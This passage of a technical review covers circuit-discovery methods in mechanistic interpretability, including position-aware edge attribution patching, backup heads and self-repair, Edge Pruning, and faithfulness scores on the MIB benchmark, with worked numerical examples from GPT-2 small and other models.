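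Haklay, Orgad and colleagues measured both problems in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, they ranked edges by their scores summed across positions, with and without taking absolute values first. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made the same way from different subsets of the prompts. When they ranked edges by their largest score at any position instead of their summed absolute score, the difference was 17.5%.

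Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), gives every node a separate copy at each position. Edges within a position keep the ordinary score. The method adds edges between positions, which represent a head at position t taking information from position t′. There are three for each pair of positions, one each for the value, the key and the query. PEAP scores them in three steps:

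1. Swap in one corrupted vector: the value at t′, the key at t′, or the query at t (only in its match with the key at t′).
2. Recompute the head's output at position t, including the softmax if the query or key changed.
3. Take the dot product of the change in output with the gradient of the metric at that output.

Suppose a head gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two positions whose values are 5 and 1, so it outputs 4.2. The metric rises by 0.5 for each unit of output. The first position's corrupted value is 2, which would change the output to 1.8, so the value edge scores 0.5 × (1.8 − 4.2) = −1.2. The first position's corrupted key would lower its weight to 0.4 and raise the second position's to 0.6. The output would then be 2.6, so the key edge scores 0.5 × (2.6 − 4.2) = −0.8.

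One backward pass gives all the gradients. Because step 2 recomputes the softmax, saturation in that head can't hide an edge between positions. It can still hide the edges that feed the head's queries and keys, since those are scored the ordinary way. A key's edge may therefore rank high while the edges that feed that key rank near the bottom.

The number of edges between positions grows with the square of the prompt's length. In GPT-2 small, these edges make up about a tenth of all edges on a 16-token prompt and more than half on prompts longer than about 150 tokens.

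### Prompts of different lengths

Separate scores for each position are hard to average across prompts because the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, a list of labelled spans that every prompt contains in the same order. In the greater-than task, "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another would both fill the subject span.

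The circuit search then treats each span as a single position. The score of an edge between two spans is the sum of the scores of the token-level edges between them, averaged over prompts. Testing the circuit on a particular prompt requires expanding each edge back into its token-level edges. Because the sum keeps the sign of each score, positive and negative scores within a long span can still cancel, which PEAP is supposed to avoid.

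Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the schemas and apply them to the prompts. In one version, Claude also received a mask that marked the tokens with the largest gradients in the model under study. The mask helped with the greater-than task. Without it, Claude put all four digits of the starting year into one span. With it, Claude separated the last two digits, which determine the answer, from the first two, as the human schema did.

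They tested the circuits on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, using 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. They mainly measured how often the circuit's top token matched the full model's. Circuits that treat positions separately reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignore positions, and were orders of magnitude smaller on the greater-than task. Part of the difference comes from how edges are counted, since a circuit that ignores positions has to include an edge at every position even if it matters at only one. Schemas made with the mask worked about as well as human-made ones, and slightly better for Llama-3-8B on the indirect-object task.

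The fixed order of spans limits the method. The name to predict comes first in half of the indirect-object prompts and second in the other half, so Haklay and colleagues had to treat the halves as separate datasets. Merging the two names into one span would have mixed the signals the task depends on.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) later applied PEAP to language models that rate text, using the expected rating as the metric. The circuits needed edges between positions because they had to compare phrases far apart in the prompt, such as a premise and a hypothesis. The prompt pairs could raise or lower the rating, so the study added a sign correction to keep these opposite effects from cancelling.

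### Shortcuts and the edges they miss

Most methods that work with features avoid scoring all pairs. Marks and colleagues score the nodes first, discard those below a threshold, compute edges only between the remaining nodes, and apply a second threshold to the edges. Their autoencoders for Pythia-70M have about 590,000 features per token position. For one kind of subject–verb agreement, a node threshold of 0.1 left 86 nodes, which can form at most 3,655 pairs. They chose this strict threshold to get a graph small enough to label by hand, and the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

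Removing a node that fails the first threshold also removes all its edges. The node may score low because its gradient is close to zero, or because its outgoing edges have large effects of opposite sign that cancel out. It may also strongly influence another node without changing the metric. Losing that influence is harmless for someone looking for a circuit, but not for someone studying how the nodes influence one another.

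A single backward pass can be enough for the selection step. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) uses one to isolate a subgraph of transcoder features for a given prompt. The selection is still relative to the output, so it also misses influence that never reaches the output.

Attribution graphs need a backward pass for each target, and Ameisen and colleagues report that these passes account for most of the cost. To economise, they sometimes build the graph outwards from the output:

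1. Compute all edges into the output logits.
2. Estimate how much each node found so far influences the logits.
3. Compute the edges into the most influential nodes that haven't had a pass yet.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the graph has reached a chosen size.

The search can miss a node that acts through many weak intermediaries. Suppose ten features each carry 2% of the influence on the output, and one earlier feature drives all ten. The earlier feature accounts for up to 20% of the influence, but the graph has no edges from it to the ten if the search stops before reaching them.

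Mazur and colleagues also build their graphs step by step. For the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], they stop at 1,000 nodes and use a score threshold of 0.001. The library *circuit-tracer* starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability, and users can limit the number of features that get a backward pass. The library's page on the Python package index, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists a default limit of 7,500 features and 256 passes per batch, which makes 30 batches. Batching uses the hardware better but doesn't reduce the total computation.

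Memory is another reason for the limit. A 1,000-token prompt with 100 active features per token has 100,000 active features, and a full matrix of their effects on one another would take 40 GB. The matrix for 7,500 features takes about 0.2 GB.

Other kinds of pruning make a graph easier to read but don't reduce the computation needed to build it. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the logits, then keep the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the graph that remains. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same thresholds. Because this pruning removes the least influential parts first, it is more likely to remove a mechanism spread over many small effects than one with a few strong edges.

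*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) has a similar problem with larger nodes, each the whole hidden state at one layer and token. The matrices of influence between tokens are dense, so turning them directly into a graph is impractical. One of its pruning modes keeps a fixed share of the influence between each pair of layers. It then discards every node without a path to the last token's final state, so dropping one weak link can also remove all the nodes that lead to it.

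Another way to reduce the number of pairs is to use fewer layers of nodes. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes circuits built from sparse autoencoders placed only at intervals in the residual stream. A third as many layers of nodes gives roughly a ninth as many pairs. The paper also selects features by training a mask, which it reports works much better than thresholding gradient-based attribution scores. The graph has no nodes for the heads and MLPs between two autoencoders, so it can't show which of them carried an effect.

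### The largest models and graphs

The largest published edge graph among these studies is for Llama-3-8B. Haklay and colleagues scored an average of 33.8 million edges per prompt on questions about which of two people a pronoun refers to. The nodes were attention heads and MLPs at each position. Every score estimated an edge's effect on the output, so computing the gradients took only one backward pass.

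*circuit-tracer* can compute influence between features in models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source tools. The transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library keeps parts of them on disk until they are needed. The recommended GPU memory is at least 15 GB for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and up to 40 GB for larger models. Ameisen and colleagues made graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic hasn't published. Their graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, and usually have tens of thousands after pruning.

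Researchers have scored single nodes in larger models. Zhang and colleagues tested their scores on a model with 32 billion parameters and tens of thousands of neurons per layer, and another group scored the attention heads of Llama-3.1-70B. These results show that computing the gradients is feasible at that size. Scoring all pairs of neurons would still require either a separate pass for each target or a list of scores that grows with the square of the number of neurons.

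## Joint effects that single-edge scores miss

A circuit search scores edges one at a time but then corrupts thousands of them together. This works only if the effects are roughly additive, and in GPT-2 small they sometimes aren't. On the indirect-object task, three late heads, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changed the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. This is because other heads, the backup name movers, take over when the name movers are missing, as Wang and colleagues had already found. When Gong and colleagues removed the eight known backups as well, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

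### Backups, and inputs that need each other

Suppose two nodes output a and b, which are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Either input alone keeps the metric at 1. The slope with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0 on the clean prompt, and the slope with respect to b is also 0, so both inputs get an attribution score of zero. A more accurate estimate of each input's individual effect would also be zero, because corrupting one input leaves the metric at 1 and only corrupting both lowers it to 0.

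In the opposite case, the metric is the product ab, so it needs both inputs.

| | Backup: 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | Both required: ab |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution score of each input | 0 | −1 |
| Measured effect of corrupting one input | 0 | −1 |
| Sum of the two measured effects | 0 | −2 |
| Measured effect of corrupting both | −1 | −1 |

When both inputs are required, the sum of their individual scores overstates the damage from removing both, since the metric can fall by only 1. This error is less harmful in a search, which will still keep both inputs.

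The two cases swap if we start from the corrupted run. With a and b at 0, restoring either backup raises the metric to 1, while restoring one of two required inputs leaves it at 0. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call the backup case an OR gate and the required-inputs case an AND gate. They built both into a one-layer toy transformer with two heads. Starting from the clean run, edge attribution patching found both edges of the AND gate and neither edge of the OR gate. ACDC found one edge of the OR gate. It cuts the first edge it tests, because removing that edge changes nothing, and then has to keep the second, so the order of testing determines which backup stays in the circuit.

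For edge attribution patching, Chen and colleagues add the score from the clean run to the score from the corrupted run. This sum is twice the average that Hanna and colleagues tried as a remedy for flat gradients. The average gives each input a score of −½ in both columns of the table, so the backups no longer rank last, and the two inputs' scores add up to the true joint effect.

To check for missed backups, Chen and colleagues removed each circuit from GPT-2 small and measured how much of the behaviour survived. They tested circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges on three tasks. Removing circuits found from both directions did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found from the clean run alone. The difference was largest for edge attribution patching.

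They also classified the edges of ACDC circuits by whether each edge turned up in one search direction or both. The edges of an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function and usually spanned few layers. Edges whose effects add up spanned the most layers. Single-edge scores may therefore be more reliable for long edges than for short ones. However, the classification is rough, since an edge close to the cutoff in either search can easily be misclassified.

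### The interaction term

For two components i and j whose outputs change by δᵢ and δⱼ, the joint effect is

effect of i + effect of j + δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ + higher-order terms

Hᵢⱼ contains the second derivatives of the metric with respect to one coordinate of i and one of j. The curvature correction for a single score uses only Hᵢᵢ, so it omits the Hᵢⱼ term. In the backup example, the mixed derivative and both changes are −1, so the term is −1 and the joint effect is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. If both inputs are required, the term is +1 and the joint effect is −2 + 1 = −1. Both results are exact.

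GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs. One Hessian-vector product per component is enough to measure all the pairwise interactions, because differentiating gᵢ · δᵢ with respect to every component at once gives the interactions of i with all the others. Zhang and Wang write that the number of products grows with the square of the number of components, which would mean one product per pair, but only the number of dot products and stored results grows that fast.

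For all edges of GPT-2 small, this still takes as much compute per prompt as about 65,000 forward passes, twice as much as patching every edge. At one pass per second, that is 18 hours, while patching every pair of edges would take almost 17 years.

Even the interaction terms for every pair could miss a backup. In the toy transformer, the two heads of the OR gate each output 1, and the next function is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is their sum and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. This function is flat around x = 2, so its first and second derivatives are both zero. The interaction term is therefore 0, even though removing both heads changes the output by −1.

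*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the joint effect of a group of components equals the sum of their single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more. For the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit, that is about 67 million interaction terms, and their sum can be large. Corrupting those 26 heads lowered the logit difference by about 4.7, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68.

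### Comparing the two directions of patching

Vaidvanathan and colleagues use a method that takes less compute to find out whether a component interacts with anything. They take the drop in the metric when they corrupt the component in a clean run, and subtract the rise when they restore it in a corrupted run. The difference is the component's interaction with everything that bypasses it. The interaction is −1 for a backup, where the drop is 0 and the rise is 1, and +1 for one of two required inputs. In GPT-2 small, it was negative for name mover 9.9 and positive for head 8.6, one of the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

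The interaction grows as the two prompts differ more. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ by one word, the head rankings in the two directions had a correlation of 0.996. On the indirect-object task, the correlation was 0.92 with swapped names and 0.51 with a corruption that changed the prompt more. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with the larger corruption was only 0.15. All of these measurements are exact, so gradient error does not contribute to the disagreement.

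Attribution scores from the clean and corrupted runs allow the same comparison for every edge with one extra backward pass. A difference between the two scores is harder to interpret, because they also differ if the metric responds nonlinearly to changes in that edge alone.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) directly measured the effects of patching pairs of heads, using ten heads from the indirect-object circuit. Heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 had almost no effect when patched alone but contributed substantially in pairs. Zhang and Wang had found that head 4.11 has the seventh-largest single effect in the same model, so whether a head seems to matter on its own probably depends on the prompts and the replacement values.

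### Chains of edges

Even in a linear network, the effects of corrupting edges one at a time can fail to sum to the effect of corrupting them together. In the earlier example, where B cancels half of A's direct effect on C, corrupting the edge from A to C changes C's input by −2. Corrupting either the edge from A to B or the edge from B to C changes it by +1. These three effects sum to 0, but corrupting all three edges together changes C's input by −1. The sum counts the route through B twice, because corrupting either of its two edges removes the whole route's effect.

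The edges along a path can all score highly even when no information travels the whole path. Suppose B is an MLP that computes two numbers. A determines the first, which only D uses, and another node determines the second, which only C uses. The metric is the sum of C's and D's outputs, and each output falls from 1 to 0 when that node's input is corrupted. The edges from A to B, from B to C and from C to the output then all score −1. A search would keep all three, although A has no influence on C.

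The edges from A to B and from B to C can both score high even if A has no effect on the output along the path through B and C. The score from A to B uses the gradient at B's input, which covers every route from B to the output, including routes that bypass C. The score from B to C uses B's entire change between the two prompts, whatever caused it. Neither score measures whether the part of B that A changes is the part that C uses. Averaging over prompts can also give both edges high scores when the path has no effect, if the first edge matters only on half of the prompts and the second only on the other half.

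*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes non-transitivity, where A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. It warns that this makes deep causal graphs harder to interpret.

Testing the path from A through B and C to the output requires a different experiment:

1. Compute B's output with A's contribution corrupted and all its other inputs clean.
2. Give that output to C alone, and compute C's output.
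3. Give C's new output to the final output alone, and record the metric.

In the example, C's output doesn't change, so the path has no effect. The path from A through B and D has an effect of −1. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' version of path patching can test a set of paths together. A gradient can also estimate a path's effect if we stop the gradient at every node outside the path. But GPT-2 small has far too many paths to score them all, so we have to choose which ones to test.

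### Self-repair in language models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers respond to the loss of an earlier one in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts. They compared every later layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer before and after the change. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

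Later attention layers produced part of the response by contributing more than before. Late MLPs, which normally push the top answer down, produced the rest by pushing it down less. Wang and colleagues had suggested that models develop backups because of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. This model was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single attention heads in several model families, on ordinary training text. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it overshot, so the right answer's logit rose after the researchers removed a head that supported it.

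Some of this repair comes from layer normalisation and involves no backup component at all. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

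Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough. An ordinary backward pass goes through the normalisation, so attribution scores include this compensation to first order. Only versions that hold the divisor fixed, such as Nanda's, leave it out.

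On the indirect-object task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair that follows removing the name movers to heads 10.7 and 11.10. These heads suppress names that other heads have promoted, so without the name movers they have less to suppress. A gradient can capture this kind of response. If a later component always cancels 70% of a head's contribution, the slope is 0.3 and the estimate is correct. The estimate is wrong when a component stays inactive until another is removed.

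Rushing and Nanda point out that circuit analysis only needs to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair often won't change which ones a search selects. They add that repair can be complete on narrow sets of prompts, which researchers usually use to study circuits.

### Hidden heroes and gradient bloats

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) tested gradients on small transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each model had 4 layers, each with 4 heads and one MLP, for a total of 20 components. The models trained on lists of 3 to 7 numbers, and Ye tested them on lists of 8 to 11. The results cover nine random seeds for reversal and ten for sorting.

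Ye ranked components by the size of the loss's gradient with respect to their weights, then by how much accuracy fell when their outputs were replaced with an average. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, and it was −0.18 in one sorting model. Ye calls components with low gradients and large effects "hidden heroes", and those with high gradients and small effects "gradient bloats".

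In the sorting models, removing one bloat, a component defined partly by its small individual effect, lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing a model's bloats together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that individual results predict, but that ratio divides the joint drop by the average drop for one bloat instead of the sum. The ten models had 35 bloats among their attention heads, an average of 3.5 per model. If Ye removed all of a model's bloats together, the individual drops would sum to about 11 points, and the joint drop would be about four times as large.

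The sorting results arguably favour the gradient. Removing the two strongest bloats caused a drop of 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the two strongest heroes, although the difference varied widely between models. The gradient ranked a redundant group highly when single ablations missed it, whereas in the backup example both methods missed the redundant group. But the experiment measured how sensitive the loss is to a component's weights, while an attribution score multiplies a gradient by a change in activation. It also didn't test edges, so it is good evidence of redundancy but only weak evidence about attribution patching.

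### Scoring again after a removal

To look for possible backups to a known set of heads, Gong and colleagues measure each remaining head's effect with the known heads present and with them removed, then rank the remaining heads by how much their effect increases. They tested how well several methods find the eight backups among the 141 heads that are not name movers.

| Method | Area under the ROC curve |
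|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.581 |
| Removing single heads | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | 0.665 |
| Increase in measured effect after removal | 0.941 |
| Increase in AtP\* score after removal | 0.938 |

Gradients did almost as well as exact measurements when used with the right comparison. EAP-IG did poorly even though its blended prompts weaken the name movers, perhaps because those prompts also remove information that the backups depend on.

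The result depended on removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the area fell to 0.40 on average. The method therefore requires knowing the main heads in advance, and it has to be run again for each new set. They tested only heads, but the same comparison would work for edges, with a second round of edge attribution patching after the removal.

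### Edge Pruning

Another approach, Edge Pruning, optimises the whole circuit together instead of scoring each edge separately. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) gives each edge a mask like Miller's but reversed, so that 1 keeps the edge and 0 corrupts it. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks to keep the circuit's predictions close to the full model's, measured by KL divergence, while a penalty pushes most of the masks towards 0. At the end, every mask becomes exactly 0 or 1.

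Because the masks change together, the gradient for one edge comes from a model in which other edges are already partly corrupted. In the backup example, if both masks are at 0.5, the slope for each is 0.5 instead of 0, which favours keeping one of the edges. But once one mask reaches 1, the slope for the other is 0 and the penalty removes it. Chen and colleagues saw this in their toy transformer, where Edge Pruning kept one edge of the OR gate and the starting values of the masks determined which one.

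Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on the indirect-object task with 30 sentence templates, keeping 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges. Each method ran on one H100 GPU. Lower divergence is better, and choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69.

| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
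| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

With 200 examples, Edge Pruning took about 130 times as long as edge attribution patching and found a much better circuit. Edge Pruning was faster with 100,000 examples, but this matters little in practice because the extra examples didn't improve the circuits that edge attribution patching found.

The method also needs more memory because it stores each node's output separately instead of adding the outputs into one stream. For CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges in this graph, each run used 32 H100s for about 35 hours. On a task with true-or-false expressions, a circuit of 1,041 edges reached 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model.

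Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small with 12 random seeds. The circuits were about equally faithful, but two circuits shared only 50% to 70% of the edges found in at least one of them. If two circuits were the same size, each contained 67% to 82% of the other's edges. Some edges also mattered inside a circuit but not in the full model, as one would expect if the circuit leaves out their backups.

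Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers that the compiler Tracr built from known programs. This is a weak test of redundancy, because Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interactions in 99 of the 129 compiled programs they examined.

### Attribution first, pruning second

Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast method before Edge Pruning to save time. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) did this with edge attribution patching in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, using a very low cutoff so that weakly scoring edges would survive the first step. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with about 6% of the edges left, the combination took 1,579 seconds and reached 75.9% accuracy. Edge Pruning alone took 2,921 seconds and reached 77.2%, while edge attribution patching alone reached 69.8%.

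The combination kept all four heads that steer the name movers (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), whereas edge attribution patching alone dropped some of them when it kept few edges. These heads work with the name movers, so their scores can be low without being zero, and a generous cutoff retains them. The cutoff can't retain a backup whose score is exactly zero, and Edge Pruning can't restore an edge that the first step discarded. Gu and colleagues tested only this task and model, and had not yet optimised the cutoff.

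### Adding up all routes inside a subgraph

In *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022) developed a way to score groups of nodes together in graph neural networks, which make predictions about graphs such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Their method uses layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique RelP takes its rules from. A group's score is the total relevance of all routes that stay inside the group from the first layer to the last.

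With 10 nodes in the group and 5 steps between layers, there are 10⁶ such routes. Because a route's relevance is a product of one factor per step, we can add up the contributions at each layer before moving to the next. This takes 5 rounds of 100 products if each factor is a single number. The method uses one backward pass, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the depth instead of exponentially. Another version also counts routes that leave the group, with a discount for each step outside it.

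Applying the same idea to a transformer would mean letting the backward pass through only the edges of a proposed circuit. This would help with chains of edges, because a chain that carries no effect would add nothing to the total. It would help less with backups, because "higher-order" here refers to sequences of nodes along a route, and with ordinary gradients every route through either backup in the example would still score zero. The method also needs a proposed circuit to start from, and Xiong and colleagues tested it only on graph neural networks.

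## Whether the selected edges reproduce the behaviour

Early comparisons of circuit-finding methods, including the one between edge attribution patching and ACDC, were based on how many edges of a hand-found circuit each method recovered. The hand-found lists contain errors, and larger circuits pass the test more easily. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) reports that a 628-edge circuit in GPT-2 small contained all seven components that earlier researchers had linked to choosing a pronoun. But 628 edges have 1,256 ends, about eight for each of the model's 158 nodes, so even a random selection of that size would touch nearly every component.

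A circuit can also match the list closely but fail because one missing edge cuts a path, or match it poorly but work well because a backup head performs the function of a head on the list. Measuring the circuit's faithfulness is more direct.

### Two measures over all circuit sizes

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests every method on the same models, prompts and corrupted counterparts. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Two of the four tasks, indirect objects and two-digit arithmetic, were already familiar to circuit researchers. The other two are multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt, and school science questions in an easy and a hard set. Researchers develop methods on public prompts and submit circuits for scoring on private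 ones. The benchmark excludes tasks that a model can't do well, which leaves eleven combinations of model and task.

If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, the two measures are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

Edin and colleagues tested GIM, their modified backward pass, on two measures, circuit performance ratio (CPR) and circuit-model distance (CMD). A higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size would have a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5.

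Mueller and colleagues test circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and join the results with straight lines. The sizes are unevenly spaced, so the circuit with half of the edges has a weight of 0.4, while the four circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer have a combined weight of 0.014.

Because of this spacing, even a method that recovers nothing until it includes every edge gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random rankings had a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75, so they recovered almost nothing.

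### How the methods ranked

The table gives the CMD for four of the eleven combinations. The last column is for a separate model that Mueller and colleagues trained to solve the indirect-object task with a circuit they had chosen. Since they know which edges are in that circuit, they can calculate the area under the ROC curve, where higher is better.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen, indirect object | Qwen, multiple choice | Llama, hard science | Known circuit (ROC area) |
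|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

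Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs performs best on average on both measures. On CMD, its lead over ordinary scores is tiny, at 0.068 against 0.075 over the eleven combinations. Without the indirect-object task in Qwen, ordinary scores are slightly ahead, at 0.068 against 0.073. EAP-IG's lead on CPR is much clearer, at 1.56 against 0.93 in the results that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) list for the same combinations in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. CPR depends on putting helpful edges first and harmful ones last, so averaging gradients probably helps mainly by giving more edges the correct sign.

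Patching each edge gave the best circuit in GPT-2 small but poor ones in Qwen, and it ranked the edges of the known circuit worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results. They used fewer prompts because the method is slow, and the method ignores the joint effects of edges. Uniform gradient sampling, a relative of Edge Pruning, learns masks that adjust all edges together, and it didn't come first either, so ignoring joint effects can't be the whole explanation. Neither method ran on the two larger models, because patching takes too long and the masks need too much memory.

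Circuits made of nodes did badly, partly because the benchmark measures size in edges and counts all of a node's outgoing edges when the node is included. A first-layer head in GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, or 1.3% of the graph, so a node circuit limited to 1% of the edges cannot include any first-layer head. On CPR, attribution patching of nodes scored 0.30 or less in seven of the eleven combinations, close to the 0.25 that a method gets for recovering nothing.

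The information flow routes method, which finds its circuit without corrupted prompts, also did badly. It keeps an edge if the source's output closely resembles the target's input. Its CMD was worse than that of random rankings in three of the eleven combinations.

### Combining scores and selecting edges

The BlackboxNLP workshop then used the benchmark for a competition. Arad and colleagues received eight circuit-finding methods from three teams, none of which replaced the gradient with a better estimate of single effects. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from ordinary gradients and both kinds of EAP-IG, and separately used EAP-IG scores as the starting values for Edge Pruning. Averaging all four sets of scores gave their best results. On the indirect-object task, CPR rose from 1.85 for EAP-IG to 2.43 in GPT-2 small, and from 1.63 to 1.88 in Qwen. On Qwen's multiple-choice questions,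 it rose only from 1.16 to 1.19. They submitted no results for the larger models.

Nikankin and colleagues instead changed how scores become a circuit. They had noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score can be positive on some prompts and negative on others. Their procedure has three parts:

1. Draw many random samples from the training prompts, recompute each edge's average score, and discard edges whose sign is unstable.
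2. Fill a fixed share of the circuit with the highest positive scores and the rest with the largest absolute scores.
3. Choose the edges with integer linear programming, which optimises the whole selection, instead of adding them greedily.

On the indirect-object task in Llama, this raised CPR from 2.08 to 2.39, but in Gemma it lowered CPR from 3.20 to 3.01. On the multiple-choice task in Llama, CPR improved from 1.05 to 1.22, but CMD worsened from 0.14 to 0.45. The multiple-choice task has only 110 training prompts and 50 private test prompts, so small differences on it are weak evidence.

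Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output. Their circuits had a CMD of 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, but 0.57 in Qwen and 0.54 on arithmetic in Llama. Arad and colleagues write that all submissions matched or beat the strongest baselines, but the Qwen and Llama results did not.

In Edin and colleagues' own tests, GIM had a higher CPR than the four-way average on both Qwen tasks and a lower one on GPT-2 small, though the test prompts may differ.

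### What changes a faithfulness score

Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, which found that faithfulness scores are sensitive to how one removes the other edges, and that a good average can hide failures on individual prompts. For example, a circuit that scores 2 on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half averages a perfect 1.

In the benchmark, ordinary scores gave a CMD of 0.29 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small when the replacement values were average activations, and 0.03 when they came from corrupted prompts. The benchmark tests every circuit with corrupted prompts, so the comparison partly favours scores computed with the same replacement. Mueller and colleagues also point out that the corrupted prompt helps to define the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to prefer the right name to a random name.

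Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the same circuits with three kinds of replacement activations. With corrupted activations, circuits in the four larger Pythia models predicted the right token 88% to 96% of the time. With average activations, accuracy across all five models ranged from 14% to 68%. With zeros, accuracy fell to near chance in the models with at least 410 million parameters.

Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any node that contributes at least one edge to the circuit. In GPT-2 small, selecting one edge from a first-layer head would then keep all 409 of that head's outgoing edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect of this practice on the edges shared by their circuits for different inputs. In Pythia-1.4B, the shared edges alone gave an accuracy of about 12%, and keeping all outgoing edges from the same nodes raised it by 85 percentage points. Testing a circuit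 with all of these edges included therefore gives little evidence about whether a method picked the right ones.

A circuit's faithfulness can depend on whether its edges are ranked by signed or absolute effect. Suppose three edges change the metric by 3, −2 and 1, their effects add up, and the circuit may keep two of them. The full model's metric is then 2 above the corrupted one. Ranking by signed effect keeps the first and third edges, for a faithfulness of 4/2 = 2, so the circuit overshoots the full model. Ranking by absolute effect keeps the first two, for a faithfulness of 1/2, so the circuit recovers only half of the full model's gain.

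A circuit that favours "Mary" over "John" but gives a third word the highest logit succeeds on logit difference and fails on accuracy over the whole vocabulary. The choice of metric may partly explain why EAP-IG, the best baseline in the benchmark, did badly when Bayat Makou and colleagues compared it with ACDC. The benchmark's baselines don't include ACDC. The table shows accuracy on a copying task.

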